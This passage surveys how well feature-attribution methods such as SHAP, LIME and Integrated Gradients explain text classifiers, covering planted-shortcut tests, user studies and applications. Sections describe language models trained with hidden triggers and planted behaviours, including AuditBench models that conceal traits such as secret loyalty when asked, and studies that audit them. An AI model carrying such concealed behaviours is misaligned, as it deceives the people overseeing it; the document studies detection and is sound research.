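Similarity fell in every row. For BERT on SST-2 it fell by about 14%, a drop that Sakib and colleagues found statistically significant (p = 0.021, 200 samples). Automatic synonym replacement can produce awkward sentences or shift the meaning, so some of the drop may come from poor paraphrases.

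A more basic problem is that the score compares different texts with the same label, rather than a text with its own paraphrase. Two positive reviews can praise a film for unrelated reasons, and there is no reason the fourth word of one should matter as much as the fourth word of the other. Similarities near 0.1 are therefore unsurprising even for perfect explanations. A direct test would match each word with its replacement and compare their importance scores, then check whether the model's response to removing them had changed too.

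The SHAP scores in this study may also have been poor. Sakib and colleagues used 100 evaluations per text, and when they masked the five highest-ranked features in the original SST-2 test sentences, BERT's confidence fell by only 0.02 on average. Eggen and colleagues reported a comprehensiveness of 0.219 for SHAP with a BERT classifier on the same dataset, though they used different cut-offs. If masking the top five words in a short sentence hardly changes the classifier's confidence, either the ranking missed the important words or the classifier barely responded to any of them, and in both cases the ranking's stability matters very little.

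## Tests against a known answer

Sakib and colleagues' masking result is ambiguous because nobody knows which words BERT relied on. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a model so that they know in advance which words it has to use, then checking whether an explanation method finds them.

### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being part of the task, like the word "Posting" in the newsgroup messages. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in film reviews and online comments. Their procedure has five steps:

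1. Choose a rule. In the simplest one, the made-up token "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
2. Copy some of the original texts, insert one of the tokens at a random place in each copy, and set the label by the rule, whatever the text says. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The models trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, and those trained without it were right 50% of the time, which is chance.
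5. Run each explanation method on these texts and count how often the planted token gets the highest score.

The fourth step provides the known answer. The 50% result shows that nothing else in the texts predicts the label, so a model that is almost always right must be using the shortcut.

Bastings and colleagues also tried two harder rules. In one, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a third special token is present. In the other, both tokens are present and the label depends on which comes first. For these rules, they measured what share of the two planted tokens appeared among the two highest scores. These are the results for short film sentences:

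| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | Recurrent network: one token | Recurrent network: token in context | Recurrent network: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, vector mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
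| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

When the rule involved two planted tokens, the method that did best on BERT found only about half of them when applied to the recurrent network. Gradient × input did well on the recurrent network but badly on BERT. On full-length IMDb reviews, its score for the recurrent network fell from 1.00 when the rule involved one token to 0.35 when it involved a token in context. A method that passes the simplest test may therefore fail on a slightly harder rule or a different model. All these figures come from a single training run per model, so small differences between them mean little.

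LIME's results also depended on how many altered copies of each text it used. With BERT and the one-token rule on online comments, LIME found the token 67% of the time with 100 copies and 98% of the time with 1,000.

Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP, but exact scores can be calculated from the Shapley formula. Suppose a text's label has a probability of 0.50 until the planted rule applies and 1 once it does, and no other word has any effect. A single planted token then scores 0.50. If the rule needs two tokens, each scores 0.25. Every other word scores zero. Exact Shapley values would therefore identify every planted token, but they would be the same for a token-in-context rule as for an ordered-pair rule, so a reader could not tell whether the order mattered.

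### Beer reviews and bird photographs

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) kept each label in the dataset with probability r and flipped it otherwise, then added a cue that matched the new label. Without the cue, a model's expected accuracy cannot exceed max(r, 1 − r). When r is 0.5, this limit is 50%, so a model that scores 97% must be using the cue.

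The study tested SHAP only on photographs of birds, where the cue was a watermark or another change to part of the image. SHAP did best of the five methods. On average, it placed 69% of its total score inside the altered region, which covered 40% of the image. Results depended heavily on the type of change. SHAP was better at finding more visible watermarks, although people most need help finding cues they can't easily see.

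For text, Zhou and colleagues used beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They tested attention weights and models that select a few words and classify the review from those alone. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and were the only words that predicted the label, but they received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs. The word-selecting models did much better, selecting almost only articles. But when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, these models also selected some articles from the other half.

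Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can also rely on the absence of a cue. If only positive reviews contained "the", a classifier could label a review negative because the word was missing. A method that scores only the words in the review could not attribute the label to the missing word.

### SHAP and planted words

There is less evidence for SHAP on text. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted words in Yelp reviews as shortcuts and calculated SHAP scores for BERT on 100 of the reviews. The planted words' average score for the top rating was 1.58 when the shortcut was strongest and 0.53 when its strength was reduced to 0.8. A faithful method should show this drop if the model relies less on a weaker shortcut, but the averages don't show how often the planted word ranked first.

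Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, planted a trigger in a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-1B. They trained it to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They made two versions, and both always gave this reply when they should. The more aggressively trained version lost much of its general ability, and its accuracy on school maths problems was 8%, compared with about 50% for the original model. This table shows the trigger's score as a share of all positive scores, so 1 is ideal:

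| Method | Milder training | More aggressive training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

If the reply had a probability of 1 with the trigger and 0 without it, the trigger would make the whole difference in every order, and even a single random order would give the exact Shapley values. Sampling error therefore can't be the only reason Shapley sampling reached just 0.669. Other words must also have changed the measured output in shortened prompts, which could easily happen if the program scored log-probabilities, because these exaggerate differences between very small probabilities. KernelSHAP estimates the same values as Shapley sampling, so estimation error probably explains much of the gap between the two methods.

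Every method failed on the milder version, which behaved more like an ordinary chatbot. This result is harder to explain. The tokenizer may have split the rare trigger word into pieces, so that the model could still respond to it with one piece missing.

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used a more natural task. They wrote each of 1,610 sentences in a male, a female and a non-binary form, and trained BERT to tell the forms apart. Only words such as "she" and "his" differ between the forms, so those words are the known answer. Integrated Gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP placed the largest share of their scores on these words. KernelSHAP was not among the top methods.

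However, the known answer in this test describes the data, and BERT may have used other words. Wilming and colleagues mention that a model could have learned to associate domestic tasks with women, in which case a faithful explanation would highlight the tasks and score lower. They also included a simple statistic, computed without using the model, that measures how strongly each word is associated with each label. It scored higher than every explanation method on BERT, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

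Researchers can also run the test in reverse by adding material that should not matter and checking that it gets low scores. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) adds both random noise and realistic but irrelevant material to prompts for writing code. Horovicz and Goldshmidt had used random words in a similar way. Researchers need to confirm that the model ignores the additions, just as Bastings and colleagues confirmed that their models used the shortcut.

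### Models with known rules

Researchers can be more certain of the answer if they set a network's weights by hand. Lee and colleagues built such networks for small tables of numbers and gave each network a single kind of behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another. The tests exposed a programming error in Captum, a popular explanation library. Its version of DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on one network, and correcting the calculation reduced this to zero.

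Even when a network's rule is known, there can be more than one correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a feature adds 3 to the output unless a switch is on. With the switch on, the output is zero, the same as when both are absent. Lee and colleagues' formula gives the feature +3 and the switch −3, because it adds the feature before the switch. Shapley values average over both orders, and neither input has any effect when the switch is added first, so the values are +1.5 and −1.5. Both answers describe the rule correctly, but exact Shapley values would count as wrong in the test. Shapley sampling still had the lowest error on the networks with cancelling features, at 0.055, while KernelSHAP had the highest, at 0.470.

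In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to recognise correctly nested brackets, such as "([])". The networks reached 100% accuracy, which they could do only by learning which brackets belong together. Jumelet and Zuidema then checked whether the Shapley interaction index ranked each bracket's partner above the other brackets. On this test, a perfect score is 1 and chance is about 0.5.

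Replacing absent brackets with vectors of zeros gave the index a score of 0.555, which is near chance, and replacing them with brackets of the other type gave a perfect 1.000. Conditional removal gave 0.989, and replacing brackets at random gave 0.876. The method and the network were the same each time, so the differences came from the choice of baseline alone.

### From planted words to ordinary text

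Jumelet and Zuidema repeated the test on a language model that judges whether English sentences are acceptable, using grammatical links between words as the expected answer. The zero baseline, which had been the worst choice for brackets, gave the index its best score, 0.746. Either the results for brackets do not carry over to English, or the model uses grammatical links less than they expected, but nobody can tell which because, unlike with brackets, the correct answer is not known.

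A planted word is easier to find than the evidence in most real texts because it decides the label by itself, while a typical review contains many weak signs of approval or disapproval. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses a masking test to compare explanation methods on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. Every competing method did much worse on IMDb reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words, than on tasks where the answer depends on a few. The comparison did not include SHAP, but SHAP scores are also harder to estimate in longer texts.

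Planted shortcuts can be less obvious. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) put one actor's name in a few positive training reviews and another's in a few negative ones, so that only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name. GPT-2 correctly classified 84% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54% after the researchers inserted the "negative" actor's name. Changing only a name let them check what the model relied on without damaging the text.

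### Hidden behaviours in large language models

*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country. The models do not disclose these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only query the model, especially ones that use other language models to write varied prompts. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped. The test measures whether an investigator can discover an unknown behaviour, a more realistic task than ranking the words in a prompt already known to contain a trigger.

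Planting a behaviour doesn't guarantee that the model will show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. Without this check, a researcher could blame an explanation method for missing a behaviour that hardly ever occurred.

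### Interventions inside the model

Researchers can also change a model's internal values and see how its output changes. Eshuijs and colleagues ran GPT-2 on a review with a planted name and on the same review with a neutral one. They then copied selected internal values from the first run into the second. Copying the values along one route, from an early layer to a few attention heads, lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 83.1% to 72.1%. The planted name lowered it to 63.5%, so that route accounts for a little more than half of the name's effect.

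Some recent work intervenes on features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few patterns from a very large set. These patterns are the features, and ideally each has a recognisable meaning, such as praise. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses these features to study models with a planted trigger that makes them answer in French. A feature in the late layers can get a high attribution score because it helps to produce French words, even though changing it does not control the triggered behaviour. The paper calls such features "passengers" and those that control the behaviour "drivers".

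Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP in this setting in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They converted GPT-2 Small's internal vectors at the last token of film sentences into 32,768 features. They trained two simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a sentence's sentiment from its features. One was linear and the other was a small neural network. They used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to a probe's output and averaged these scores over 2,000 sentences.

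For comparison, they strengthened one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. They did this for 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects. "Importance" compares their sizes, "direction" also accounts for their signs, and bold marks statistically significant results.

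| Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | **0.256** | −0.054 |
| Raw weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | **0.410** |
| SHAP, neural probe | **0.279** | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural probe | **0.278** | −0.046 |

SHAP gave some indication of which features influenced GPT-2's next word, but not of whether they made it more positive or more negative. Even the result for importance is fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on random sets of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

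SHAP may still have described the probes correctly despite these results, and its scores for the linear probe are exact. The interventions measured GPT-2 itself, which may use its features differently from a probe trained afterwards.

The averaging also makes the direction result hard to interpret. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is

weight × (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the background sentences)

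Both sets of sentences come from the same collection, so the difference in a feature's average activation should be close to zero. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.30 in the test sentences. If the 100 background sentences happen to average 0.27, the score is +0.06, and if they average 0.33, it is −0.06. The sign then depends mostly on chance, which would explain why the probe's raw weights predicted direction so much better. SHAP scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. For the linear probe, their average correlation with the direction of the effect among active features was 0.14, which is low but better than the −0.31 for the averaged scores.

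In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences and checked whether SHAP picked out the features whose activation had changed. It did fairly well after they added a clause expressing sentiment (AUROC 0.792), but was close to chance after they deleted the only sentiment word (0.520). GPT-2 usually did respond to the deletions, and its preference shifted in the expected direction in 77% of them. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. SHAP may also have more trouble with absent evidence in general, as Zhou and colleagues found with missing watermarks. All of these results come from one small model, one layer and one task.

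### Why human labels are not the answer

Many datasets include passages that people have marked as the reasons for a label. These human rationales show what people would rely on, but a model can reach the same label in another way, so they may not show what the model used. In Zhou and colleagues' beer reviews, a person would mark phrases such as "one of the best I have ever had". The classifier could use only "a" and "the", so a faithful explanation would barely overlap with the person's choice.

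According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, methods that do well on tests of the model's behaviour often fail to find the words people marked. Either the explanation or the model could be the cause, and the human labels can't show which.

Labels for retrieved documents have the same problem. *MaxShapley* (2025) presents a faster way to divide credit among the documents behind a chatbot's answer. On two of its datasets, its scores matched the relevance labels better than full Shapley values did. The paper suggests that the faster method is more stable because it needs fewer judgements from a language model. But a chatbot that can answer without the relevant document may not use it, so a method can match the labels better while describing the chatbot less accurately.

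## Studies of people and reports from use

People use explanations to predict what a model will do, to decide whether to accept its answer, or to find its faults. Researchers have tested all three uses, but seldom with SHAP scores for text. Most well-known experiments on text used LIME or gradients, while the main study of data scientists used SHAP on tables of census data.

### Predicting a model's behaviour

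In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested 32 undergraduates on models that classified film reviews and census records. In one test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they saw one input with the model's answer and predicted the model's answer to an edited version. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants could not do well just by working out the correct label.

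They were right 62.7% of the time on film reviews and 70.7% on census records before seeing any explanations. The table shows the change afterwards, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly always gives the same label) | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype (a similar known example) | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary (edits that change the label) | −1.9 | +5.3 |
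| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's result on census records was statistically significant (p = 0.014). Even if no method worked, ten independent comparisons would have about a 13% chance of producing at least one result that strong. The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit on text, since the 95% interval for LIME on film reviews runs from about −9 to +11 points. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

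Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, let people experiment with the model. Their 173 participants worked with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task on which people are right only about 60% of the time. Participants guessed the classifier's answer, then edited the review to lower its confidence without changing the stay it described. In training rounds, most groups saw highlighted words that updated as they typed. In test rounds, nobody saw highlights. These are the results for BERT:

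| Explanation in training | Correct guesses | Labels changed, training | Labels changed, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a linear surrogate | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved the guesses. In the test rounds, only the list of cue words led to a statistically clear improvement in editing. These were the words with the largest weights in a linear model that imitated BERT with 88% fidelity. A fixed list is probably easier to remember than new highlights for every review. Someone who knows a few words that push BERT toward "fake" can use them in an edit without being able to predict how BERT will classify a whole review.

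More than half of people's first deletions were among the fifth of words that LIME ranked highest, so LIME's poor result was not due to people ignoring it. But editing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words highlighted by Integrated Gradients or the surrogate, so LIME may have picked less influential words.

Experiments with people are slow, so some researchers have a language model make the predictions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations. For example, a language model might guess a classifier's answer from the review alone and score well even if the explanation was poor.

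### Deciding whether to accept an answer

Several earlier studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the system in those studies was more accurate alone than with a person. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the system 74.6% and the system alone 87.0%. So any explanation that persuaded people to agree with the system more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood the explanation.

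Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, the system highlighted words chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the law questions, people wrote the explanations.

On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the system 84%. Together they scored 89% when people saw only the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights for that answer. No type of explanation significantly improved on confidence alone in any of the three tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, which helped when it was right and often hurt when it was wrong. Replacing LIME's words with the researcher's own choices did not significantly change accuracy,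 so more accurate word scores might not have helped much.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses the review data and suggests why. The highlights contained almost no useful information that people lacked, which makes sense because most readers can already tell that "awful" is negative. In an experiment on deceptive text, where people know less about what to look for, all three types of explanation improved their decisions. Sentiment classification is convenient for researchers, but it may be one of the tasks where explanations help least.

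Explanations do not guarantee good decisions on harder tasks either. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 2,452 people judged whether texts came from a person or an AI, with a written explanation beside each text. Before the researchers tried to improve the explanations, people were right 51.3% of the time. They answered "human" for 61.2% of the human texts and 58.8% of the AI texts, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The 51.3% accuracy alone does not show whether the explanations helped, hurt or made no difference.

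Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, used SHAP, though on tabular data. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI system's suggestion and then made a final prediction. Some saw SHAP scores as a bar chart or written out as text. Others saw highlights that did not come from SHAP, or no explanation.

The suggestions raised participants' accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, but always accepting them would have given 73.3%. When the system disagreed with a participant's first choice, the participant switched to the system's answer 48% of the time if that answer was right and 34% if it was wrong. Text explanations were especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched to right answers 77% of the time and to wrong ones 73%.

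The study cannot show how much of this was due to SHAP, because the groups with bar charts and text received suggestions from a trained model, while the other groups received suggestions that the researchers had fixed in advance. It gives clearer evidence on attention. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation did not follow it. Everyone's first choice agreed with the system in that case, so they had little reason to read on.

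### Data scientists and SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists examining models that predicted income from census data. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so needs no post-hoc explanation. The researchers had planted five faults in the data, and they also asked a question that participants could not answer from the plots. For one fault, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, so the models learned to associate 38 with a high income.

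Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of these six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Only four noticed the problem with age. One SHAP user compared average ages in the data, found that they matched the plot and concluded, "All's good!" The plot was probably right about the model, which had learned the false pattern, but the user mistook agreement between the plot and the data for evidence that the data were sound.

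Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, 97 of them with SHAP plots. For about half of the participants, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Participants who saw these false plots had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real ones, but they rated the explanations as equally reasonable and were about as willing to deploy the model. Experience helped somewhat, but the result suggests that many users would not recognise an unfaithful explanation by looking at it.

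SHAP users read the plots less accurately than users of the additive model and reported more mental effort. Some participants trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available, even though they did not fully understand the numbers.

Adding text to a plot can make it seem clearer. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), one group gave SHAP plots an average clarity rating of 1.55 without text, 2.64 with a generic explanation, and 3.28 with an explanation that a language model wrote for the context. Participants with specialist knowledge could read the plots without this help and preferred short outputs. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) measured usability and satisfaction when 20 people used KernelSHAP and two other explanation methods in a no-code program. These measures are useful for designing software, but they do not show whether an explanation is faithful.

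### Reading highlighted words

People can also misread correct scores. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people sentences with words coloured by score and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one of the words had been to the model. If people relied only on the colours, nothing else about the word should affect their ratings.

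| Study | Participants | Scores | Effect of word length | Effect of word position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reviews | 50 | Random | Yes | No |
| German factual sentences | 25 | Random | Yes | Yes |
| English reviews | 60 | Integrated Gradients | Yes | No |

Colour had by far the largest effect in the first study, but longer words also seemed more important, up to about eight letters, probably because they have a larger coloured area. Showing the scores as bars removed the effect of length. People's own opinions also mattered. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was hard to see why a full stop would be important.

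*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) extended Schuff and colleagues' earlier study to SHAP. It showed people Wikipedia sentences coloured with random scores for 64 participants and with SHAP scores for another 36. Word length and the scores of neighbouring words affected the ratings in both groups. With SHAP, a word with a low score tended to seem more important if the next word belonged to the same phrase and had a higher score. For example, a high-scoring "York" might make a low-scoring "New" seem more important. If the first word had a medium score, the same kind of neighbour could make it seem less important.

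These effects make it risky to compare words by their colours, even if the scores are exact. They are also a reason to score whole phrases, as HEDGE does, though these experiments did not test whether people read phrase scores more accurately.

Readers of SHAP and LIME plots may be unable to identify words in languages written from right to left. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, found that standard plots can put the letters in the wrong order and break the joins between them. They used text-recognition software to read 200 plot labels in each of four languages, then divided the number of character corrections needed by the length of the original text. A perfect label scores 0, and a score near 1 means the word is essentially unreadable.

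| Language | Standard plot | Common workaround | Zia and Malik's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.361 |

The SHAP values were unaffected. The software scored 0.374 for Urdu even on larger, clearer labels, so it probably causes most of the remaining error in that language. Zia and Malik did not measure how well people could read the corrected plots. In June 2026, a new version of Matplotlib, the plotting library that SHAP and LIME use, fixed the standard labels for Arabic and Persian but broke the common workaround in all four languages. Anyone still using that workaround may get unreadable labels without an error message.

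### Abusive language

Moderators may want to know whether a classifier flagged a post because of its words or its author. In *Explainable Abusive Language Classification Leveraging User and Network Data* (2021), Wich, Mosca and others gave a classifier the text of posts along with information about users' earlier posts and social connections. The added information could improve classification, and the researchers used SHAP to look for bias in how the model used it. In *Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Mosca, Wich and Groh used explanation methods to show that information about users influenced the model's decisions, an effect that comparing accuracy alone would not fully reveal.

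This is a sensible use of SHAP, because a high score for the author gives an auditor something specific to investigate. The auditor can submit the same post under different accounts to see whether the label changes. Unlike the SHAP score, that test does not depend on a baseline, although some combinations of post and account may be unrealistic.

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) cites a study of hate-speech detection by Wang and others. The study found that explanations based on the input could flag biased predictions but were unreliable for choosing fair models.

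### Detecting attacks on text classifiers

An attacker can sometimes change a classifier's answer by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. In *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations* (2022), Huber and others trained a second model to detect these altered texts from their SHAP scores. The detector beat the best earlier method on two benchmarks, needed few training examples and in some cases worked on new datasets without retraining.

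The detector needs only a pattern of scores that differs between attacked and ordinary texts. Unfaithful scores could also contain this pattern, so the detector's success does not show that the scores are faithful. Faithfulness matters less here than in an explanation for a person, because the detector's accuracy can be measured directly.

### Court judgments

El Kacemi and colleagues tested faithfulness. They used LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involved. They then trained it again with a penalty intended to reduce stereotypes and compared the two versions on fairness and on the sufficiency of their SHAP explanations, a measure of faithfulness for which lower scores are better.

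| Tokens kept | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The penalty made sufficiency worse in all five training runs but did not make the model fairer. The average gap between ethnic groups in predicted violations went from 0.119 to 0.117, and the gap for gender went from 0.149 to 0.156. Both changes were within the normal variation between runs. A penalty that used randomly paired words had similar effects. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that a change in explanation quality cannot be used as a sign of a change in fairness.

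The sufficiency scores are harder to interpret. With ordinary training, keeping ten times as many tokens hardly changed them, although a good ranking should bring the prediction closer to the original as more of the important words return. KernelSHAP used only 128 altered copies of each document, which could have up to 512 tokens, so its rankings may have been poor. But Integrated Gradients, which does not rely on such sampling, gave similar scores of 0.128 to 0.124. Both sets of scores may mainly reflect how LegalBERT responds to a document that is almost entirely masks. If so, the penalty may have changed that response more than it changed the quality of the explanations.

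The explanations also cover only part of many cases, because SHAP cannot score passages that the model never received. About 80% of the training documents were too long for LegalBERT, so the program kept only the beginning and end of each.

### Explanations judged by expectation

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) ask whether Shapley values for financial text agree with what people in finance would expect. In one example, they apply FinBERT, a sentiment classifier for financial text, to a statement that a company reported strong earnings for the quarter. On a scale from −1 to 1, FinBERT scored the statement 0.94 and a neutral baseline sentence −0.04. The Shapley values were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter".

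Chen and Guo also prove that if a word always raises the score compared with its replacement, its Shapley value cannot be negative, because that value is an average of contributions that are never negative. With three phrases and a stated baseline, computing exact Shapley values for FinBERT takes only eight runs, so the values describe how the model responds to the eight sentences it was run on.

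However, agreement with financial knowledge tests plausibility. If FinBERT had wrongly learned that "strong" was bad news, an analyst looking for faults would need to see a negative score for the word.

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) relies even more on expectation. Kancharla compared SHAP, Integrated Gradients and attention rollout (which combines attention weights across layers) on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. He concluded that Integrated Gradients was the most reliable because it consistently highlighted words such as "wonderful", while SHAP's scores were noisier and varied between runs.

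The comparison defines faithfulness as whether the highlighted words plausibly influence the prediction. It gives no deletion scores and does not use a planted shortcut, so its rating of "high faithfulness" for Integrated Gradients means little more than that the highlights looked sensible. The variation in SHAP's scores is a more useful observation, but the comparison gives neither the number of samples nor a measure of the variation, so it is hard to tell whether SHAP or the set-up caused it.

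### Warnings during surgery

Some of the strongest evidence that Shapley explanations can be part of a useful system comes from medicine rather than from work on text. In 2018, Lundberg and others described a system that warns anaesthetists of hypoxaemia, a dangerous fall in blood oxygen, and shows which factors raise the patient's risk. They trained it on records of more than 50,000 operations. According to Bansal and colleagues, anaesthetists predicted hypoxaemia with an AUROC of 0.66 on their own and 0.78 with the system.

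That is a large improvement for specialists on an important task, but the system alone scored 0.81. The anaesthetists saw the predicted risk and the reasons together, so the comparison does not show how much, if at all, the reasons helped.

Lundberg and others reported that the explanations broadly agreed with medical research and with what anaesthetists already knew. This agreement again supports the explanations' plausibility more than their faithfulness. The explanations could still be useful if they point to something a doctor can change, such as a ventilator setting. But since a Shapley value does not predict the effect of a change, the doctor would need other evidence before making one.
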